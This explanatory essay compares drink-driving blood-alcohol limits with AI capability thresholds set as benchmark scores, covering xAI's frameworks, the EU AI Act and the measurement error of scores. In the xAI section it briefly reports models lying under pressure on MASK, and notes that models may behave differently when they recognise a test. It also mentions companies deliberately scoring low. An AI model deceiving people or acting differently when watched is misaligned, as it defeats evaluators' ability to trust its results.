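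In Virginia Beach, drivers at 0.01 percent had about half the crash risk of drivers with no alcohol in their blood, and the Grand Rapids data contain a similar dip. Borkenstein's team thought that either a small drink improved people's driving or these people were better drivers for some other reason. Allsop's analysis favours the second explanation. People who said they drank every day crashed much less often than people who drank once a year or less, and regular drinkers are more likely to have a little alcohol in their blood. When Allsop divided the drivers into five groups by how often they drank, the dip disappeared. In every group, drivers at 0.01 to 0.049 percent crashed between 6 and 46 percent more than those with almost no alcohol, though few of these differences would be statistically convincing alone.

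Daily drinkers at 0.08 to 0.109 percent had about the same crash rate as sober drivers who rarely drank. This could reflect tolerance, or differences in age and driving experience. Either way, two drivers on opposite sides of a 0.08 limit could be equally dangerous.

### No natural place for the line

On the curve that Lacey and colleagues fitted to the Virginia Beach data, the relative risk is 2.07 at 0.05, 2.61 at 0.06, 3.22 at 0.07, 3.93 at 0.08, 4.73 at 0.09 and 5.64 at 0.10. Each extra hundredth of a percent raises the risk by about a fifth to a quarter, with no sudden jump at 0.08.

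Some of that smoothness comes from the researchers' formula, which cannot produce a sudden step. They needed such a formula because only 18 crash drivers and 23 controls had readings from 0.05 up to 0.08. The raw counts from Grand Rapids are bumpier, with a relative risk of 2.0 for the band starting at 0.09 and 5.2 for the next one. That jump is weak evidence for a limit of 0.10, because the second figure depends on only 14 control drivers and the estimate has dropped back to 3.6 by 0.12.

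Allsop also reported that 0.080 to 0.089 was the lowest band with a statistically significant excess of crash drivers. Parliament set the British limit at 0.08 the next year. The lowest significant band depends on the size of the study, so it doesn't show where danger begins. With twice as many drivers in the same proportions, the excesses at 0.06 and 0.07 would have been significant too.

Legislators can therefore use the curve to see roughly how much risk each limit allows, but they have to decide how much risk to accept. Norway chose 0.02, Utah 0.05 and the other American states 0.08, and the crash studies are compatible with all three.

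### The same reading, different risks

The relative risk also depends on which crashes researchers count. In Grand Rapids, drivers from 0.08 to 0.109 percent were about twice as likely as sober drivers to crash with another driver, but nine times as likely to crash alone. Many drivers in two-car crashes were not at fault, so including them makes alcohol look less dangerous than it is. Severity also matters. Most of the Virginia Beach crashes damaged only property, and a driver there at 0.05 percent had twice the usual risk. According to AAA's *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), drivers from 0.05 to 0.079 percent are at least seven times as likely as sober drivers to die in a single-vehicle crash.

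The risk at a given blood alcohol level also depends on the driver. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that, at a level of about 0.09 percent, the risk of fatal injury in a single-vehicle crash was 11 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 and over, and 52 times for men aged 16 to 20. A legislature can set a separate limit for young drivers, as Utah does by forbidding anyone under 21 to drive with any measurable alcohol. It can't set limits according to individual tolerance, because officers can't check that at the roadside.

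Drivers can also be dangerous without alcohol. In Virginia Beach, 95 percent of the drivers in crashes had no alcohol in their system, and fewer than 3 percent were at or above 0.08, compared with only 0.4 percent of the control drivers. A limit of 0.08 therefore identifies a small group of drivers whose crash risk is several times normal, but leaves most crashes to other laws. It covers a much larger share of deaths, since crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver account for about 30 percent of American road deaths.

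### What happens when the line moves

If alcohol causes crashes and drivers respond to the law, lowering the limit should reduce crashes. Utah provided a test when it cut its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 on 30 December 2018, 21 months after the governor signed the law.

Thomas and colleagues compared monthly crash figures with projections based on earlier years. In the first 12 months under the new limit, crashes per mile driven were 9.6 percent below the projection. The share of crash drivers with a recorded alcohol level over 0.05 was 22.5 percent below its projection. Between 2016 and 2019, deaths per mile fell by 18.3 percent in Utah and by 5.9 percent in the rest of the country.

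The law can't explain all of this. If drinkers are as small a share of crash drivers in Utah as in Virginia Beach, even ending all drink-driving would hardly reduce total crashes by 10 percent, so something else was probably making Utah's roads safer. Crashes had already fallen 11.5 percent below the projection before the limit changed. News of the law may have contributed to that early drop, since about a quarter of drinkers surveyed in 2018 thought the limit was already 0.05. The finding about drivers over 0.05 comes from very few cases, because 96.5 percent of crash records gave no alcohol level for any driver. Drinkers in a minor crash may also have had more reason to avoid reporting it after the change.

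A newer study, *Utah's Move from 0.08 to 0.05 BAC Per Se Policy* (Li, Fell and colleagues, 2026), deals with some of these problems. It compared the change in crash deaths in Utah's counties with the change in six neighbouring states. Alcohol-related deaths fell more in Utah, but other crash deaths did not. We would expect this pattern from a drink-driving law but not from a general improvement in road safety.

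But their main comparison uses only 2016 and 2019, so the best evidence for the law comes from a single, unusually good year. Utah had 27 alcohol-related deaths in 2019, then 48, 61 and 67 in the next three years and 47 in 2023, according to *Report on Utahs 0.05 BAC Law* (2024). The later rise doesn't show that the law failed, because the pandemic disrupted driving everywhere and deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes rose nationwide by a quarter between 2014 and 2023.

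If Utah's law saved lives, it was probably mostly by changing the behaviour of people who would have driven well over either limit. Thomas and colleagues found that the share of crash drivers over 0.15 fell as much as the share over 0.05, and Li and colleagues also found reductions at higher levels. In 2024, only 6 percent of Utah's drink-driving arrests involved readings between the new and old limits, and the average reading was 0.15, according to KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country*. When the state surveyed drinkers in 2019, 22 percent said they had changed their habits, most often by arranging a way home before going out.

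Scotland made the same cut in 2014, with a different result. People drank less in bars and restaurants, but crashes, injuries and deaths did not change. According to NHTSA's summary of the research, the researchers noted that no special enforcement followed the change. This is a reasonable explanation, because drivers who don't expect a test have little reason to worry about the limit. It is less convincing given what happened in Utah, where officials ran no large publicity campaign either and called their explanatory video *Business as Usual*. But Utah was already spending more on overtime patrols against impaired driving.

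Most of the wider evidence favours lower limits, though the results are mixed. AAA cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, in which lowering the limit to 0.05 or less was associated with an 11.1 percent fall in fatal alcohol-related crashes. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of 14 American studies, in which moving from 0.10 to 0.08 cut alcohol-related crashes, injuries or deaths by 5 to 16 percent. But *Not a Sip* (Ramasco, 2025) found no sizable fall in deaths and no significant change in drinking from laws that forbid driving after any alcohol. A lower limit probably prevents some deaths in many places, but legislators can't be sure that it will in theirs.

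Scotland's experience suggests that if ministers lower the drink-drive limit in England and Wales, as they have consulted on doing, they should also plan for more roadside testing.

### Cannabis: a number without a curve

Some legislatures have copied the alcohol model for cannabis by setting a blood limit for THC, its main psychoactive compound. In Washington State, a driver with 5 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood commits an offence, whether or not they are impaired. In Colorado, the same level only allows a jury to infer that the driver was impaired.

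The crash evidence for THC limits is far weaker than for alcohol limits. In Virginia Beach, drivers who tested positive for THC were 1.25 times as likely to crash as drivers without drugs. After Lacey and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol, the figure was 1.00, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 1.22. They warned against concluding that driving after using cannabis is safe. Most of the crashes were minor, and some of the drivers who tested positive may no longer have been impaired, because THC stays in the body long after its effects wear off.

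Other researchers have found a higher crash risk among cannabis users. A meta-analysis of nine studies, which Lacey and colleagues describe, put it at 1.92 times the normal level. In a New Zealand study, drivers who said they had used cannabis in the previous three hours were 3.9 times as likely to be in an injury crash, but the association disappeared when the researchers also allowed for speed, drinking, seat-belt use and sleepiness. A case-control study, *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk*, shows the gap between the two drugs most clearly. Cannabis alone was associated with 1.76 times the odds of a fatal crash, and alcohol alone at 0.08 or more was associated with 58 times the odds.

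A modest average risk doesn't rule out a limit, since alcohol at 0.05 only doubles the risk in the Virginia Beach study. The larger problem is that these studies compare people who test positive with people who don't, while a legislature choosing 5 nanograms over 2 or 10 needs to know how risk changes with the amount. The amount of THC in the blood is also a poor guide to how affected someone is. Because THC dissolves in fat, its level in the blood drops quickly after smoking, while the user may still be impaired, and regular users can carry measurable amounts for days. A limit can therefore miss a recent smoker and convict a sober regular user. NHTSA (2018) told federal officials that no method exists to measure how much of a drug a driver has taken or how impaired they are.

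THC is also harder to measure than alcohol. Among Virginia Beach drivers who gave both saliva and blood samples, 368 had THC in their saliva, but only 250 of them also had it in their blood. Another 83 had it only in their blood. A breath test can misstate blood alcohol by enough to matter near the limit, but it rarely differs from a blood test on whether someone has been drinking.

Alcohol was unusually well suited to a per se limit. In every city researchers have studied, a higher blood alcohol level means a higher risk of crashing, over the range that matters. Crashes are also easy to recognise and count, so researchers could check the limit against crash data, and check again after legislators changed it. They still needed a great many crashes. Grand Rapids had only about 200,000 people but 27,000 crashes in three years, and the study still found just 67 drivers between 0.080 and 0.089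 percent. Where the feared harm is rare or has never happened, as with some of the disasters that AI thresholds are meant to prevent, researchers cannot draw a risk curve from past cases.

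## Where have AI thresholds been written as benchmark scores?

No AI benchmark has a risk curve like the one for alcohol, but a few companies and advisers have proposed score limits. The most literal ones come from xAI, which makes the Grok models. In February 2025 xAI published a draft risk management framework with example maximum scores for six benchmarks of knowledge and skills that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

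| Benchmark | What it tests | Example ceiling | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology lab skills | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists), 35.4% (best model, January 2025) |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty lab procedures | 50% | 79% (human experts) |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in lab procedures | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) |
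| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company planned to set the actual ceilings in a later version. Under the draft, xAI's safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok's scores stayed within the stated thresholds. This resembles a per se limit, except that xAI said the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks indicated by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model that is good at hacking but helps defenders more than attackers.

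Every example ceiling is below the reference scores beside it, and on four of the six benchmarks an existing model had already exceeded the ceiling. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, scored 17 points above the WMDP-Bio ceiling. The ceilings make more sense as limits on what a new model will tell people than as limits on what it knows, because xAI is very unlikely to have planned to release a Grok that knew less biology than GPT-4. The draft uses the scores to judge xAI's safeguards, which were to include training Grok to refuse harmful requests and filtering the questions it receives and the answers it gives. A model gets no marks for a virology question it declines to answer, even if it knows the answer, so it can stay under 15 percent whatever its ability. Its score is therefore a poor measure of what it could do for someone who gets around the safeguards, or who steals the model and removes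 them.

The draft also left out details that a legal limit would need. California defines its breath limit in grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. In xAI's reference score for Cybench, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts, but the draft doesn't specify the number of attempts for its 30 percent ceiling. It also describes BioLP-bench as open-ended in one place and multiple-choice in another. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a ceiling of 20 percent would be below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

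### Two numbers, then none

xAI's first full framework, dated 20 August 2025, dropped all of these ceilings and set two different limits (xAI, 2025). An update that December kept both (xAI, 2025). A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure.

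The first limit is explicitly a test of safeguards. A low answer rate shows the model refuses those questions as the testers worded them. The framework does not specify whether testers must also try the tricks people use to get around refusals.

The MASK limit is less closely connected to catastrophe, although xAI used it to manage the risk of people losing control of a model. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the instructions push it towards a falsehood. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Critics of the framework objected that going along with such a role has almost nothing to do with whether a model would pursue dangerous goals of its own. A model with such goals might also behave well whenever it detected a test, and xAI acknowledged in the framework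 that models may change their behaviour when they recognise one.

The limit was also very loose. MASK counts evasive answers separately from lies, so a model could pass while answering hardly any questions honestly. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in 14 percent.

xAI soon released a model that exceeded even this limit. About a week after the August framework, its model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. These may be good reasons, but the limit as xAI had written it made no exception for weaker models or programming tools. In drink-driving terms, the company accepted the reading and argued that the driver was safe, which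 a per se limit does not allow.

In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) gives no numerical limits. It promises "safety margins" of unstated size and weighs test results alongside other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. xAI still refers to thresholds, but an outsider can't tell what score would reach one. The company moved from a rule with provisional numbers to a standard in sixteen months.

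One argument for the change is that a fixed number can go out of date quickly. In December 2025 xAI relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. By June 2026 it was warning that frontier models could already give meaningful help in planning and carrying out attacks. A company using its judgment can take account of this without amending a rule. But if xAI's limit had not been a number, the critics of Grok Code Fast 1 could not have seen that the company had exceeded it.

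### A score that starts an inquiry

Magic, a start-up that builds AI programming tools, set a threshold of 50 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. If a model exceeded that score at the end of training, Magic would put in place a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, along with plans for dealing with them, before developing the model much further or releasing it to the public.

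Magic used the score as an easily obtained sign that a model might be good enough at other things to need a proper examination, though solving programming puzzles is not dangerous in itself. Slurred speech similarly gives a police officer a reason to ask for a breath test. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the company wastes some money on testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody examines a model further if it stays below the threshold. For example, a model trained mainly on biology might be poor at programming and never reach it.

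### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act also uses a number to pick out models for closer attention, but the number measures the computation used in training. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators are to use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the article does not specify a benchmark or a score.

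The EU AI Act sets a threshold on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. Compute is a cruder proxy for ability than a benchmark score because it ignores the quality of the training data and methods, but a company can estimate it before the model exists. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, therefore requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will.

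With its notification, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it "meets that requirement". The company may therefore accept that its model is very capable but dispute that it is dangerous, whereas a driver charged under a per se limit cannot accept the alcohol reading and argue in defence that they were safe to drive.

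However, the company bears a heavier burden than a driver who faces a presumption. Timmie McNeal needed only to raise a reasonable doubt on the impairment charge. An AI company has to convince the Commission, or its model stays in the systemic-risk class.

A company with a model in that class takes on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and breaks the law only if it neglects them. The threshold is more like the weight above which a lorry driver needs a different licence than like an alcohol limit. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect these duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, and to have a model withdrawn from the market.

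The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the size and quality of its training data, the computation used to train it, its benchmark results, and how many businesses use it. A benchmark score is therefore one piece of evidence among several, as the breath reading was on McNeal's impairment charge. A company can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but it must give new reasons.

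Article 51 lets the European Commission change the compute threshold and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that fill in or update the details of an existing one. The Commission could use this power to make scores more important. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is a demanding condition, because a benchmark could easily be a strong predictor of capabilities but not of risk.

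### A formula for the most advanced models

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a European benchmark threshold. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren were among 15 outside experts who advised the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The proposal has no legal force, and the editors warn readers not to take it as the Commission's position.

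Its central assumption is that a model that does well on one general benchmark will usually do well on others. If so, a single number can capture most of the difference between models, and a regulator can set a threshold for that number without picking one test.

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four public benchmarks to show how this would work. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. The other two were HumanEval, which has short programming tasks, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Scores are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others, so the researchers put them on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by a measure of its spread.

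They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds which weighted sum of the scores varies most between models. The technique treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. If models that are good at one test are good at the others, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its overall score. In this experiment the first component accounted for 69 percent of the variation between models, and the second for 18 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first as general capability.

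The resulting formula uses the original benchmark results, written as fractions from 0 to 1. It multiplies the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were the closest together, so each extra point is a larger difference relative to the spread. Once the scores are on a common scale, all four benchmarks have almost the same weight.

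The regulator then chooses a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as their example.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
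| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 |

The proposed cut-off is 0.99, which is GPT-4o's score with the exact multipliers. With the rounded multipliers in the published formula, GPT-4o would just miss it. Nine of the 33 models reached 0.99, while Mistral Large fell slightly short at 0.94.

The result depends more on the choice of reference model than on the statistics. If the researchers had used o1-preview, another OpenAI model in their sample, the cut-off would have been 2.79 and only two models would have reached it. They leave this choice to the regulator, to make on legal, policy and risk grounds, and suggest that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic than GPT-4o. Legislators faced a similar choice when setting alcohol limits, but they could consult crash studies to see how much danger each limit would allow, whereas the formula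 only ranks models by ability.

A simpler version of the proposal puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights can still come from a principal component analysis, which makes them almost exactly equal in this example, or the regulator can set them by how important it thinks each benchmark is. With equal weights, GPT-4o gets 0.64 and Mistral Large 0.63. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend this version if the regulator wants a method that more people can understand.

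### Screening and updating

The proposal uses a tiered screen to avoid running every benchmark on every model. A company would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if its model scored below 65 percent. Otherwise it would run GPQA-diamond and MATH, where the cut-offs are 40 and 45 percent. Only models that passed this stage would need the remaining tests, which would include more expensive practical tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software. All these percentages are illustrative.

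The screen and the formula can give different results. Suppose a model scored 60 percent on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, 90 percent on MATH and 95 percent on HumanEval. The formula would give it 2.2, far above the cut-off, because strong results on some benchmarks make up for a weak one. But under the screen, the company would have stopped testing after MMLU-Pro. Such uneven models are probably uncommon, since abilities tend to rise together, but a company that specialises in mathematics or programming might well build one.

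Companies might run the tests themselves, so the proposal also specifies how to run them. For the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model gets no worked examples and reasons step by step before answering. For three of the four, the company averages the scores from three runs. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest ways to discourage companies from deliberately scoring low.

They recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score close to the maximum, and they thought HumanEval might already have reached that point by May 2025. The cut-off also has to change because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, the cut-off rises, and a model that was above it can fall below it without changing.

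A drink-driving limit on this principle would apply each year to that year's drunkest drivers. That could be a sensible way to decide which drivers to watch, but a driver who fell below the line only because others drank more would be no safer than before. Likewise, a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. That ability may matter less if defences have improved, but the formula does not measure defences.

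The formula identifies advanced models, which are not necessarily the hazardous ones. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Hobbhahn and colleagues say their work does not address whether the method is suitable for classifying models as a systemic risk. They also point out that adding programming tests would not help assess a model's biological capabilities. A regulator could still use the formula as Magic used LiveCodeBench, to decide which models need a closer look.

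### What the Commission has done since

The European Commission (2025) announced the Joint Research Centre's collection of expert reports in October 2025, and said the experts' work had informed its guidelines on which companies have to comply. It had not made the formula law by the following summer. Its text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25 operations and contains no benchmark score.

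An internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The longer the threshold stays the same, the worse it fits the Act's own definition, because the law will presume that all these models match the most advanced ones when most of them do not.

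Meanwhile, enforcement has begun. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The scientific panel that advises the office has existed only since June. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still working out the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

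### Thresholds in words

Most of the leading companies have written their thresholds as descriptions of what a model can do, not as benchmark scores. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar threshold for models that gave novices meaningful help with biological and chemical threats, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Both thresholds are about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, which is closer to the harm itself than a benchmark score is.

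Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 came closer to setting a number. A model reached one of its cyberattack thresholds if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. An evaluator would have to estimate the attack's cost with and without the model, because no test gives the reduction directly.

These companies use benchmark scores only as evidence. OpenAI's framework had "indicator" thresholds for automated tests, and Google DeepMind's had "alert thresholds". A model that reached one might have the capability in question, and people at the company then had to decide whether it did. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company judges its own model. Jurors convicted few drivers under Britain's old impairment standard, and a company has more reason than they did to be lenient.

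Legislators have also defined thresholds with descriptions instead of scores. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with any listed "precursor" trait. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalise AI systems that already exist. Like a number, a description can cover too much, and the consequences are serious when the rule is a ban.

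California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. Under the definition quoted in xAI's December framework, a model must contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as one where the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. Drink-driving law instead sets an exact figure for a proxy, the driver's alcohol level, and none for the danger itself.

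SB 53 lets large developers choose the proxy. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

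A benchmark limit that a company sets for itself can therefore gain legal force. xAI published its December framework two days before SB 53 took effect and stated that it complied with the law. While that framework was in force, its limit of a 1 in 2 dishonesty rate on MASK was arguably the closest thing in American law to a per se limit on a benchmark score. However, xAI could have pointed to its clause about benefits outweighing risks. The state would find it much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to use its overall judgment than that it had exceeded a numerical limit. SB 53 thus gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, even where the public would learn more from one.

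## How exact is a benchmark score as a measurement?

Two careful testers can measure the same model against a numerical limit set by a company or legislature and get different scores. Part of the difference is due to chance, which they can calculate. A much larger part can come from the prompts and software they use.

### The number of questions

A benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand questions out of the many its makers could have written. A model that can answer half of all such questions will rarely get exactly half of one particular set right. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one set and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

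sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 50 out of 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent range is about two standard errors either way, here from 40 to 60 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample and that each one is a separate test, but neither is quite true. Benchmark makers pick questions for being hard or interesting, and they often write several about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a "clustered" version of the formula for questions that belong together. When testers ask the same questions repeatedly, the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper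 on software for these calculations.

### An example: GPT-4o at the cut-off

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as the example cut-off in the formula they proposed for the European Union. They did not give a standard error for the score. The table gives one, calculated from GPT-4o's results, the formula's multipliers and the number of questions in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o's result | Standard error | Multiplier | Standard error × multiplier | Share of total variance |
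|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.735 | 0.004 | 2.60 | 0.010 | 0.7% |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 0.439 | 0.035 | 3.27 | 0.115 | 80.5% |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 0.476 | 0.014 | 2.30 | 0.032 | 6.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.902 | 0.023 | 1.98 | 0.046 | 12.8% |

For GPQA-diamond, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198), or 0.035, and multiplying it by 3.27 gives 0.115. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the standard error of the whole score is √(0.010² + 0.115² + 0.032² + 0.046²), or 0.13. The constant subtracted in the formula adds no error.

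Almost all of this comes from GPQA-diamond, which has few questions and the largest multiplier. MMLU-Pro has 60 times as many questions and contributes almost nothing. Quadrupling the number of GPQA-diamond questions would reduce the total to 0.08, but such difficult questions are expensive to write.

The 95 percent range around the cut-off of 0.99 runs from 0.74 to 1.24. If a model scores inside this range, we can't tell which side of the cut-off it belongs on. Four of the 33 models in the experiment do: GPT-4o itself, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. Each GPQA-diamond question adds about 0.017 to the score, so Mistral Large, at 0.94, would have reached the cut-off with three or four more correct answers. If its true level is 0.94, it would score above the cut-off on about one in three fresh sets of questions.

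Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the formula by adding random errors of about 5 percentage points to every benchmark result. The ranking of the models changed little. Their figures imply that 23 of the 528 pairs swapped places, and they concluded that the method was robust enough for practical use. That is reasonable for a ranking, but models with similar scores are the most likely to swap, and a regulator would have trouble with those near the cut-off.

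If the legal test is whether a new model is at least as capable as GPT-4o, the cut-off is also a measurement, and the error in GPT-4o's score counts too. The standard error of the difference between the two scores could then be as high as 0.18. It is usually lower, because both models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. A tester can use this by comparing the models question by question. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes one such comparison, in which Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 solved six problems that Opus 4.8 missed, and missed two that Opus 4.8 solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Opus 5 was better.

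### What repeated runs can fix

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and *evalci* warns that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove this variation. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models handle invented words, found that models running on companies' cloud services still varied between runs.

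Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 87 of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions right and fails the rest. It will score 44 percent on every run, and even a thousand runs won't show how it would do on other questions. If a model instead had a 44 percent chance of getting each question right, its score would vary from run to run, and averaging many runs would remove nearly all the error.

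The squared standard error after k runs is (B + W/k)/n, where B is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. B and W add up to p(1 − p). Suppose they are equal, which is a guess for illustration. The three runs that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for three of the four benchmarks would then reduce GPT-4o's standard error from 0.13 to 0.11. Unlimited runs of those three benchmarks would reduce it only to 0.09.

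B counts as measurement error if the law limits a capability, because the 198 questions are then a sample. If the law instead limits the score on those exact questions, B no longer counts, and the standard error after three runs is about 0.05, based on the same guess. California's legislature made a similar trade-off when it defined the drink-driving offence by breath as well as blood.

### Wrong answer keys

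A benchmark's marking key can be wrong, and then every run repeats the mistake. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, reports a second check of answers initially marked incorrect. The check found three valid alternatives from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and one from the best human participant.

Errors like these lower the scores of strong models the most, because a weak model would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway. If 5 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, a model whose correct score is 90 percent loses about 4.5 points, and one whose correct score is 44 percent loses about 2.2. On GPQA-diamond, a difference of 2.2 points changes the result of the European formula by 0.07. Some of the error cancels out if the regulator sets the cut-off by testing a reference model with the same faulty key, but a model much stronger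 than the reference will still appear closer to it than it really is.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledged that GPQA-diamond may contain wrong or unanswerable questions. They chose MMLU-Pro over the older MMLU partly because it has better answer labels. Errors in the answer key also make it harder to tell when a benchmark has stopped being useful. They would retire a benchmark when the three best models score within a percentage point of the maximum. But if 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 95 percent, so they would let the regulator lower the official maximum.

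### The same model in different software

Testers also have to decide how to bring out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. They choose how to ask the questions, which tools the model may use and how long it may think. On MMLU-Pro, many of the highest published scores came from showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow no examples and only one attempt.

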